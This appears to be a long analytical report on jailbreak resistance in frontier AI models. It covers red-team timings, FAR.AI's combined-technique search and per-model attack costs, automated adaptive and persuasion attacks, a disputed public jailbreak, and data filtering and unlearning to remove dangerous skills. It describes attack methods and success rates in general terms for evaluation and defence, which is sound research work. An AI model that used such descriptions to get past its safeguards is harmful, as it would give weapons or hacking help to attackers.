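In 2026 the institute tested GPT-5.5 and found a universal jailbreak for cybersecurity after six hours of work, The Decoder reported. The jailbreak worked on every malicious request OpenAI supplied, including multi-turn ones, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the institute could not check how effective the final version was because the version it received had a configuration problem.

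GPT-5.6 went through several rounds of testing and repair, and the institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round. According to OpenAI's system card, the testers often needed only hours to find one, and some kept working through long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak the institute reported. The institute expected further testing to turn up similar ones.

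These results, from 10 minutes to seven hours to six hours, don't show that progress stopped in 2026, because the seven hours were for biology and the six for cybersecurity. The GPT-5.6 testers also had help that no criminal would get. They could read the exact wording of OpenAI's policy and the monitoring model's reasoning, and they saw at once how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. An outsider who gets a refusal has to guess which layer caused it.

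The testers found another universal jailbreak in every round, which is more worrying than the hours it took them. If each repair had blocked a whole class of attack, later rounds should eventually have produced no jailbreaks. The testers' repeated success suggests that the repairs fixed only part of the underlying weakness.

Fewer figures are available for how long outside testers took to jailbreak the models that followed. In a short first round of testing on Fable 5, the UK institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak but did not complete one. OpenAI bases its claim that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol partly on external testing, but its safety overview gives no hours or costs for that testing. OpenAI later admitted that resistance had slipped during the development of GPT-6.2 Astra, which is a reason not to assume that each release improves on the last.

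### What well-known techniques can still do

Expert time is scarce, and two experts may attack the same model in very different ways. FAR.AI tried to make the comparison repeatable for its leaderboard by using the same prepared attacks on every model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 67 known techniques, mostly adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The team drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together 500 more.

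They tested each combination on harmful requests in five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, they began with eight requests per domain and dropped any combination that succeeded on fewer than half. They tested the remaining combinations on 24 new requests, again requiring success on at least half, and tested those that passed on the domain's full set of 72 requests (360 across all five domains). They counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the full set for one domain.

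Of the random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks of Grok 4.5 in at least one domain, and 18 were universal jailbreaks of Gemini 3.1 Pro. The red-teamer did far better, with 385 of 500 combinations succeeding against Grok 4.5 and 231 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. None of the 1,500 combinations was a universal jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues used the random search to estimate what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak and confirm that it was reliable.

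| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

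FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives lower prices, including $58 for Grok 4.5 overall and $24 for its cyber safeguards. These are the average amounts FAR.AI spent per jailbreak it found. The announcement also reports that the $58 attack worked in every domain tested, but the random search found no universal biology jailbreak for any of the four models.

The $14,200 figure is a lower bound and depends mainly on how long FAR.AI searched. If three in every 1,000 combinations worked, a random search of 1,000 would still find no working combination about 5% of the time. The team can therefore be 95% confident only that the true share is below three in 1,000, which means an attacker would have to try more than 330 combinations on average. Grok 4.5's biology safeguards have the same bound as Fable 5's, but that doesn't show they are equally strong.

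Scoring errors also weaken the biology results. Three automated judges decided whether each answer was harmful, relevant and detailed enough. Timm and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with human labels on 600 answers. The judges wrongly reported a success in only 2.3% of failed attempts, but they missed 23.6% of real successes, and 33% of those in biology. At that rate, a technique that worked on every biology request would be expected to score about 67%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. The absence of biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore weak evidence of resistance. The result for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is firmer, because they also withstood the attacks in cybersecurity, where the judges missed only 11% of real successes.

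A more important limit is that FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Adam Gleave, who leads the organisation, said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the test was deliberately not the hardest possible one. None of FAR.AI's 1,500 combinations produced a universal jailbreak of GPT-5.5, for example, but experts at the UK institute found one in six hours. People who can invent new techniques can still jailbreak the best-protected models, even though ready-made ones have stopped working.

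The gap between companies does not seem to come from a shortage of ideas, since other developers already use every defence that FAR.AI's minimum standard requires. Newer models from the weaker developers were not consistently better. The red-teamer's combinations included 10 universal biology jailbreaks of Grok 4.3 and none of Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four domains.

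FAR.AI ran these tests in late June and July, and the companies have since released stronger models. A gap seems to remain. In Gray Swan's November figures, single attempts to get help with chemical weapons worked about four times as often on Google's Gemini 4 Neon as on GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Thousands of single successes

Another outside study seems to contradict FAR.AI's result for Fable 5. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports 620 successful jailbreaks of the model, all found automatically. Franco heads the AI security laboratory at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The study used 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including hate speech, fraud, cybersecurity and child safety. A separate language model without safeguards wrote the attacks. Five judge models from different companies then assessed each apparent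 success, and Franco counted it only if at least four rated the answer harmful.

Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 and the newer Fable 5.1 all faced two classes of attack. In an adaptive search, an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompt in response to the answers, while in persuasion it rewrites the request once to make it more convincing. Each model faced 15,652 attempts, one of each class for every request.

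| | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate, both classes | 2.72% | 5.76% | 8.19% |
| Adaptive search | 5.02% | 8.52% | 8.75% |
| Persuasion | 0.42% | 3.00% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that drew any answer | 56.1% | 91.0% | 76.4% |
| Adaptive search, answered attempts only | 9.7% | 10.1% | 12.1% |
| Persuasion, answered attempts only | 0.7% | 3.1% | 9.5% |

Franco counted every harmful answer to a single request, while FAR.AI counted only techniques that worked on most requests in a domain. If a domain had 100 forbidden requests and 40 techniques that each worked on three of them, the techniques together could unblock all 100 requests, but each would work on only 3%, far below the 75% that FAR.AI required. An attacker who needed one answer could get it, but one who needed 50 related answers would have to search again for a working technique for almost every one.

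The studies also cover different subjects. FAR.AI tested only domains linked to weapons and hacking, which companies guard most carefully, while most of Franco's requests concerned other harms. In cybersecurity, the two classes of attack succeeded 134 times against Opus 4.8, but only four times against Fable 5 and 17 against Fable 5.1. But they succeeded in 45.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 when the requests were about psychological manipulation. Franco's taxonomy has no separate category for chemical or biological weapons, so the study is little help in judging the safeguards that developers care about most.

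Both studies found that fixed disguises rarely work. Franco tried encodings and ready-made role-play templates nearly 47,000 times on each of two models. They worked 17 times on Fable 5 and 80 times on Opus 4.8.

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, did worst, which is the strongest evidence in the study against steady progress. Part of the difference may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 than for the other two and has not rerun Fable 5 against it. But a stronger attacker can't explain why attack success rates on child-safety requests under adaptive search roughly halved between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Franco considers the direction of the change defensible but its exact size uncertain.

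The ranking also depends on how many of the five judges must agree. Fable 5 ranks best whatever the number, but Opus 4.8 ranks worst if one or two are enough, and Fable 5.1 ranks worst if at least three must agree.

Much of Fable 5's advantage under adaptive search came from not answering at all. When Franco counted only the attempts that drew an answer, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 failed about equally often. An attacker still gets nothing from an unanswered attempt, so the failure rate over all attempts is the better measure of what an attacker gets. But a model that doesn't answer nearly half of hostile prompts may also not answer honest users whose questions look similar, and the study did not measure how often that happens. Fable 5's lead under persuasion is more impressive because it remains when Franco excludes unanswered attempts.

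Franco concludes that even the best models are "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure". That is fair if any harmful answer counts as a break, but too strong for Fable 5's cyber safeguards, which failed in about one attempt in 350.

### The disputed jailbreak of Fable 5

People also argued publicly about what counts as a break shortly after Fable 5 launched in June. A well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator announced on X that they had "liberated" the model, and posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. An Anthropic spokesperson denied that this was a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. Pliny's claim was separate from the Amazon finding that led to the shutdown.

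Anthropic said that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information available in public sources. It also said that Pliny had merely coaxed the model into continuing after it had refused, which is possible with nearly all language models. According to the company, the separate classifiers guarding against the worst dangers had stayed in place. It reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had got past them to produce genuinely dangerous material.

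Anthropic's claim about where the answers came from is plausible, since Fable 5 passed blocked requests to Opus 4.8. A user who did not notice the switch could easily mistake the weaker model's answer for the stronger one's. A month later, FAR.AI tested 1,500 combinations of common techniques and found no universal jailbreak for chemistry, explosives or cybersecurity, which also supports Anthropic on the narrower point.

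But Anthropic was using a strict definition. Training a model to refuse is also a safeguard, and someone who talks the model out of a refusal has bypassed it, even if the answer turns out to be harmless. The classifiers were not aimed at psychological manipulation, so the fact that they stayed on offers little reassurance about it. Screenshots can't settle the matter, because an outsider would need the full conversations, a record of which model wrote each answer, and an expert to judge whether the answers would help anyone do harm.

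### What a jailbroken model can still do

A jailbreak is less useful to an attacker if it makes the model less capable, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. If every successful jailbreak reduced the model's capability as much as the more damaging of the two disguises that Anthropic tried on Claude Opus 4, attackers who got past the safeguards would receive bad advice.

Stronger models lose less of their capability when jailbroken. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Many of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bug bounty programme and from expert red-teamers at the British and American government institutes. The study used harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology, so that it could compare each model's answers with and without the jailbreak. For each jailbreak, it tried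 ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would.

Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal score on average. Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. Much of the difference came from coded prompts, which only the stronger models could reliably read. Scores fell more on tasks that required reasoning than on those that required recall. Averaged over all the models, the loss was 21.8% on the test that demanded the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that demanded the least.

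Averages understate the problem, because an attacker will choose the jailbreak that least reduces the model's ability. In February 2026 the UK institute showed that automated search can defeat the classifiers protecting deployed models. Zhu and colleagues found that a jailbreak produced this way lowered Opus 4.6's score by only 2%. Some elaborate codes also got past the classifier fairly often, but they reduced the models' ability by roughly a third.

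Long tasks may be different. In a preliminary test, several of the jailbreaks cut the performance of a version of Opus 4.6 by an average of 40% on a task requiring many steps. That could seriously hinder a hacker who wants the model to carry out a whole break-in. But OpenAI found almost no loss on a set of cybersecurity tasks that could take hundreds of steps. With blocking switched off, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 83.0% of them with OpenAI's best universal jailbreak and 83.6% without a jailbreak.

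Zhu and colleagues studied only Anthropic's models, and most of their 28 jailbreaks do not get past current classifiers. They also assume that performance losses on harmless biology questions carry over to harmful ones. Still, they seem right to advise developers not to count on a jailbreak making a model less dangerous unless they have tested that model, that jailbreak and that kind of task.

### Attackers' automation against defenders' investment

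Automation has made attacks cheaper. Franco's attacks needed no human expert once they were running, and more than half of the adaptive searches that succeeded did so at the first step. FAR.AI's random search needed only a collection of known techniques and a few thousand dollars. Davies said that each time developers improved their safeguards, the institute's attacks became more sophisticated, and that the field was "a long way from cracking it".

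Defenders can also automate, and they have more computing power than most attackers. OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single A100, a common AI chip. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of the cybersecurity tasks with the safeguards on, and on none after repairs. Yet the UK institute's testers, who had inside knowledge of the safeguards, kept finding other jailbreaks within hours.

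On this evidence, Anthropic and OpenAI are ahead of people who rely on published techniques, at least in the most dangerous subjects, but behind skilled teams with time and good tools. Attackers can also choose the easiest target. Someone who wants help with a chemical weapon and gives up on Fable 5 could turn to a model that costs about $100 to break, provided that it is capable enough. Safeguards could improve on average for years without making much difference to that person.

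The time testers take to find a jailbreak can't, on its own, show whether developers or testers are improving faster. If developers make a jailbreak four times as hard to find while testers become four times as efficient, the measured time stays the same. A testing body could measure each side's progress separately by keeping old attack tools and old protected models, then testing every combination of old and new tools and models. The hours below are invented.

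| | Last year's safeguards | This year's safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Last year's attackers | 2 hours | 40 hours |
| This year's attackers | 30 minutes | 10 hours |

The top row shows that the safeguards have become 20 times as hard to break, and the first column shows that attackers have become four times as fast. Attackers once needed two hours to break the safeguards of the time and now need ten, so the defenders have gained ground. If attackers now needed only one hour, they would have gained ground, even though the safeguards had improved by every test that used old tools.

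The testing body could keep using old software tools, but it would need new human teams of similar skill each year, because testers can't forget what they have learned. It would need several teams each time, because how long one team takes to find a jailbreak depends so much on luck. All the teams would need the same access and the same definition of a universal jailbreak, with separate results for each subject. They should also record how much of the model's ability survives a jailbreak and how many harmless requests the safeguards block.

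FAR.AI's leaderboard already provides part of this, because it runs the same attacks on each model and is meant to continue with new releases. It will become less useful if developers train their safeguards on the published techniques without improving against others, so the testers would have to keep some attacks secret. They would also have to publish the hours spent by teams that found nothing. If one team breaks a model in six hours while nine others give up after 100, reporting only the six hours would make the safeguards look far weaker than they are.

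## Whether a dangerous capability can be trained out of a model

An attacker gains nothing by jailbreaking a model that lacks the dangerous skill. The publisher whose chatbot must not reveal the ending of a novel could train it to refuse, but the model would still contain the ending, so a jailbreak could bring it out. The publisher could instead try to make the model forget the ending, or build the chatbot from a model that never read the last chapter and so doesn't contain it.

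Forgetting is harder to judge, because a model may have lost the knowledge or may only have stopped showing it. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call the first removal and the second suppression. Researchers usually test for the difference by fine-tuning the model (training it further) on the forbidden subject and measuring how much text it needs to catch up with an ordinary model. If it catches up quickly, it probably still had the knowledge. Most users of a hosted model such as Fable 5 can't retrain it, so for hosted models the test matters mainly as evidence of what the model still contains.

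### Leaving the material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, the researchers first filtered out documents on biology related to weapons. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject, then removed every training document that contained at least two of the terms. This strict filter removed 8.42% of the documents from the main stage of training and 9.36% from the final stage. In a weaker version, a classifier reviewed the flagged documents in the final stage and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

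The filtered models did no better than chance on WMDP-Bio, a test of weapons-related biology, when they had to complete the answers without seeing a list of options. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss in unrelated skills. They then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid those added safeguards but didn't restore the filtered knowledge.

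This much fine-tuning costs about $50 in computing, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026). O'Brien and colleagues expect that collecting the right text would be harder, since the public WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

But in some fields the omitted data is freely available. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with up to 3 billion parameters to predict the structure and behaviour of proteins, and left all viral proteins out of the training data. This made the larger models clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, but they stayed about as good with other proteins. Protein sequences are mostly public, and restoring the lost performance took less than $80 of computing even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so it might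 become an obstacle for much larger models.

Filtering whole documents is imprecise because an article about greenhouse farming may mention a foodborne infection in only one sentence, yet the filter must keep or drop the whole article. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead. They used medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models (61 million to 1.8 billion parameters) were too small to have dangerous skills worth measuring. A classifier labelled each token using the words on both sides of it, since "virus" may refer to a disease or a computer program. They then hid the medical tokens from the model during training.

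The largest model trained on data filtered in this way predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The model scored close to guessing on two medical exams and did slightly worse in biology. Filtering also had more effect on larger models. The model could still learn to refuse medical questions, and refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model with the same refusal training, so a developer can use both methods.

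In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) cite a study that found data filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. They add that developers often don't report how much data they filtered, which makes it hard to work out why some filters work and others don't.

### Making a trained model forget

Unlearning starts with a finished model, so it takes far less compute than training a new one. Researchers most often use Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU) as the method for comparison. It trains the model so that its activations on forbidden text point in a random direction, while its activations on other text stay the same. The model then gives poor answers on the forbidden subject.

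RMU is easy to undo. For the largest model in Rathi and Radford's study, undoing it took a thirteenth of the text needed to undo token filtering. Even training on ordinary material can reverse most of its effect. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied RMU to a 35-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3.5, and the model's score on WMDP-Bio fell from 83.2% to 44.1%. After 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning, the score rose to 78.3%.

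In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) moved unlearning into the original training. They also used medicine as a stand-in, and first removed the most medical documents, which made up 20% of the text. After every 50 ordinary training steps, which change the parameters to make a text more probable, they took one reverse step to make the most medical of the removed documents less probable.

The largest model, with about 1 billion parameters, needed 2.09 million tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. That is about twenty times the 0.10 million needed after filtering alone; filtering followed by RMU required 0.15 million. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the text the model was trained on, roughly the length of a few hundred research papers.

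Filtering alone looks far weaker here than in the *Deep Ignorance* study, partly because the two studies measured different things. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well their model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues asked theirs questions. A model can probably pick up the vocabulary and style of medical papers long before it learns the facts in them.

### Confining the knowledge to parts that can be removed

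A developer can also let the model learn the dangerous subject, but only in a part of the network that can be removed later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia and reserved a small part of each layer for biology. Text labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters, as in the gradient routing that Wybitul proposed for access control. They switched the reserved parameters off for a tenth of the other text, so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved parameters to zero.

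The model then needed 92 million tokens of biology text to catch up with an ordinary model, compared with 13 million after RMU. The original training data contained only about 137 million tokens of biology, so an attacker would have to supply about two-thirds of that amount. After strict filtering, a model needed just as many tokens to catch up. The new method used 5–6% more computation than ordinary training to reach the same general performance.

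Its main advantage over filtering is that it tolerates labelling mistakes. In a smaller experiment, Shilov and colleagues tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish stories, and deliberately left a fifth of the Spanish, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. The part of the network not reserved for Spanish learned only as much Spanish from those tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000. Once the reserved part had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text also changed mainly that part.

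Jin and colleagues adapted the idea to models that companies have already trained. Large models often contain many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Jin and colleagues found the experts that were used more for hazardous text than for ordinary text, copied them, and weakened the originals. They continued training so that hazardous text changed only the copies, which were unavailable for ordinary text. They then deleted the copies and applied a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

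In the Qwen3.5 model, this lowered the WMDP-Bio score by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a broad test of general knowledge by less than 3. During the same 250 million tokens of standard fine-tuning that nearly undid RMU, the WMDP-Bio score rose only from 32.4% to 42.8%, where guessing would give 25%. But in this procedure, the developer does the fine-tuning with the removable experts still attached and deletes them afterwards, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if a stranger downloaded the finished model and trained it on biology.

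| Method and model size | Subject removed | What it took to restore it | Cost to other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering, 6.9 billion parameters | Weapons-related biology | Resisted about 300 million tokens | None found in unrelated skills |
| Document filtering, protein model, 3 billion | Viral proteins | Under $80 of computing | Almost none for other proteins |
| Token filtering, 1.8 billion | Medicine | 13 times as many tokens as RMU | Slight loss in biology |
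| Filtering with reverse steps, 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million tokens | Some loss in biology |
| Reserved parameters, 254 million | Biology | 92 million tokens | 5–6% more computing |
| Removable experts, 35 billion | Weapons-related biology | Partly returned in ordinary fine-tuning | Under 3 points on a general test |

Removing a dangerous capability from a model, if it were possible, would be useful to a company like Anthropic, which offers one model in two versions. If Anthropic could remove the hacking skills from Fable 5, a universal jailbreak would give an attacker much less, and vetted users could keep the complete model.

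### Dangerous information in the prompt

If a reader pasted in the last chapter of the novel and asked who did it, a model that had never seen the ending in training could answer as well as any other.

O'Brien and colleagues gave models trained on filtered data 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about biological threats. The models did well once they could see the abstract. A model with a search tool can fetch such text, so filtering gives little protection when the information is easy to find online. But the questions were meant to be trivial with the abstract available, so the result doesn't show that a filtered model could turn dozens of papers into a workable plan.

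Circuit breaking, a technique applied after training, scrambles a model's activations when they resemble those for the forbidden subject. Models trained on filtered data and then given circuit breaking mostly failed the questions, even when given text containing the answers. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the text.

### Whether a model can fix bugs without finding them

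Many programmers would notice if a chatbot could no longer find security flaws, whereas most people would hardly notice if it knew nothing about dangerous pathogens. Katie Moussouris, who had read the Amazon report, argued on the Luta Security blog that Fable 5 had complied because the requests were defensive. She wrote that the ability to answer them "cannot be removed without making the model worse at fixing bugs". Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, agreed and called security exploits the most important category of bugs for coding models to fix.

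The argument is convincing for finding flaws. A model can't add a missing check if it doesn't recognise that the check is missing, and it would probably leave the same check out of its own code. Writing a test for the patch is nearly as hard to separate. These two tasks account for most of what Amazon's researchers got from the model.

The argument is weaker for working exploits. To take control of a computer, an attacker has to do much more than trigger a flaw, and a programmer who repairs code rarely needs those further steps. Claude Opus 4.8 was good enough at programming to serve as Fable 5's fallback, but it seldom produced a working exploit in the Firefox test that Mythos 5 usually passed. A model can therefore be useful for repairs without being good at exploits. But Opus 4.8 is the weaker model overall, so this doesn't show that a developer could lower Mythos 5's exploit score that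 far without making it worse at repairs.

CyberScoop reported that the open letter Moussouris signed says Mythos-class models have both skills, but two skills that are strong in the same model can still be separable. Most defenders who do need exploits are professionals who could apply for a less restricted version.

Jin and colleagues also removed hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from their models, and general skills stayed largely unchanged. They measured the removal with a multiple-choice test, so a model with a low score might still be able to find a flaw in a real program. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. Anthropic's repair of Fable 5 doesn't answer that question, because the company added a classifier and left the skill in the model.

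### Why biology may be easier to separate

O'Brien and colleagues noticed that filtering works better on scientific knowledge than on tendencies such as toxic language. They suspect this is because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents, which a developer can find and remove, while tendencies don't depend on precise knowledge. The skill of fixing bugs is similarly hard to filter out, because a model can learn it from almost any collection of code.

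The protein experiments support the idea that biological knowledge is more specific. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the damage stayed mostly within those families. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering alone raised the error by 1.27 on medical questions and 0.44 on biology questions. Adding the reverse steps raised these figures to 4.09 and 0.59, so the extra damage fell almost entirely on medicine, even though the two subjects overlap considerably.

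Moussouris's argument still applies to a smaller group of people. A model that knows nothing about dangerous viruses can't help someone develop a vaccine against them, even if it remains good at the rest of biology. Some of the danger may also come from general laboratory skills, such as working out why an experiment failed. Filtering out facts about particular pathogens wouldn't remove those skills, and removing the skills too would make the model less useful to nearly every biologist.

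### Capability control as a separate goal

Developers usually treat limits on dangerous skills as part of alignment, which means training a model to follow people's intentions and values. Siddiqui and colleagues want to separate capability control from alignment. Alignment depends on context, since an answer that is fine in a chemistry lesson may be wrong elsewhere, and attackers exploit this by inventing a suitable context. Capability control would set limits that hold in every context, even when someone deliberately tries to get around them. For example, a model would never give detailed guidance on making a human pathogen more lethal, no matter who asked or why.

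Siddiqui and colleagues would enforce limits on a model's capabilities through its training data, its parameters, and filters around the finished system. Because filters can leave a skill in the model, capability control doesn't always mean removing it. The practical value of capability control may lie mostly in testing. A model can refuse every harmful request in a test and still retain all its dangerous knowledge, so a developer with a separate goal for capabilities would also have to test what the model can do without its safeguards. Siddiqui and colleagues admit that current tests often miss hidden capabilities, and that nobody can yet certify that a capability is absent.

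Siddiqui and colleagues argue that even a perfectly aligned model could not be relied on to refuse dangerous requests, because it would have to judge their context, which an attacker can fake. They also conjecture that capability control, rather than alignment, causes most of the performance loss from safety training. They cite models that refuse harmless requests as evidence, but they have not measured the two effects separately.

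Absolute limits are much better suited to preventing a model from helping enhance pathogens than to preventing it from writing exploits, because a limit on exploits that held in every context would stop authorised testers as well as criminals. Siddiqui and colleagues list dual use as an unsolved problem, and their proposal seems most workable for a short list of things that almost nobody should get from a commercial model.

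### Working out what was removed

A strong model might work out dangerous knowledge from the harmless facts it still has. Siddiqui and colleagues accept that this possibility makes absolute guarantees very difficult. Casper and colleagues note that language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from scattered pieces of training data, but they leave open whether dangerous skills can emerge in practice from filtered data.

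Maiwald and colleagues partly measured this by fine-tuning their largest model, which had been trained without viral proteins, on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only. This improved its predictions about mutations in viral proteins, closing 63% of the gap to the original unfiltered model on one set of tests and 33% on another. Harmless data restored part of the missing skill, but the missing data still mattered, because an unfiltered model given the same extra training stayed ahead.

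Most of the experiments above used models much too small to recover lost capabilities by reasoning, so they are a poor guide to how long removal would last in a leading model. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as models grew, but they warn that the trend could reverse. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from a handful it finds with a search tool.

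Removal of a dangerous capability will probably last longer in biology than in software. A model that has never read about a type of exploit can still run a program, try an idea and see within seconds whether it works. Reasoning can narrow down which mutations might make a virus spread more easily, but confirming that one does usually takes a physical experiment.

Siddiqui and colleagues argue that removing a capability isn't futile, because making it more expensive to recover stops most realistic attackers, even if it can't stop one with unlimited resources. Retraining costs of $50 to $80 are too low to support that argument on their own. The argument is stronger for a hosted model, because an attacker can't retrain it and the model has to work out the missing knowledge on the developer's computers. Rathi and Radford expect that a filtered model would have to reason at length about the forbidden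 subject, which would give classifiers much more text to detect the attempt in.

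## What release choices can and cannot do about a dangerous capability

A developer that can't remove a dangerous skill from a model still has to decide who may use the model. It can keep the weights on its own computers and sell access, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. It can publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. It can also admit a few chosen users first and the rest later. Goertzel argues that the capability persists whichever option it chooses, because somebody else will build a similar model, steal this one, or work out the same things from public knowledge. Only a safeguard that somebody runs can then limit unauthorised use. The release decision determines who runs that safeguard and who can audit, bypass or repair it.

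How much this argument matters in practice depends on timing. A company achieves almost nothing by closing its model if an equally dangerous open model appears the next day, but it achieves a great deal if the open model takes ten years to appear.

### How a capability gets out

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to Project Glasswing because of its hacking skills. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month, and sceptics cited in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* point out that it matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. OpenAI probably developed these skills independently, since companies that train similar models with similar amounts of computing tend to reach the same skills at about the same time. Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* describes the latest gains as the continuation of a long trend. In early 2025, for example,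 researchers extended the trend on a software engineering test and forecast a rise from roughly 60% to 87% by early 2026, which was about right. When a skill follows a trend, competitors can expect to reach it without stealing anything. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, which is still only a temporary lead.

A competitor can also train its model on the answers of a better one, a method known as distillation. Graphistry tested GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and its researchers thought the model might be an illegal distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). The researchers offered no proof, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios.

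Sources disagree about how much skill a copier gains this way. A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 said that such models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026) replied the next day, in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cyber skills of the earlier GLM-5.1. The safeguards on closed models may slow the copying, because a model that refuses to write exploits gives a copier few exploits to learn from. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this may be why Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was weak at writing exploits. If that is right, a closed model's safeguards delay the spread of the skill as well as blocking individual users.

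Stealing a model's weights would be the most complete way to escape the developer's control, since the thief would have the whole model without the classifiers around it. Goertzel lists theft among the ways a determined attacker gets a capability but gives no example. Theft has narrower effects than publication because a thief would probably keep the weights private, so only one group would gain the capability.

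### How long closure lasts

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates how far open models trail closed ones at hacking. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it tested two open Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for earlier closed models that did equally well. It measures the lag as the time between the release dates.

One test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding vulnerabilities and cryptography. The easiest tasks suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the hardest require ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, from June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February, so it was four months behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind.

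AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack by itself. The main one requires 32 steps across about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Averaged over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long task, even if it has the hacking skill for the next step.

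The two tests together give a lag of 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI did not tune the open models for its tests, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The simulated networks had no defenders, so the tests don't show how any of these models would do against active defenders.

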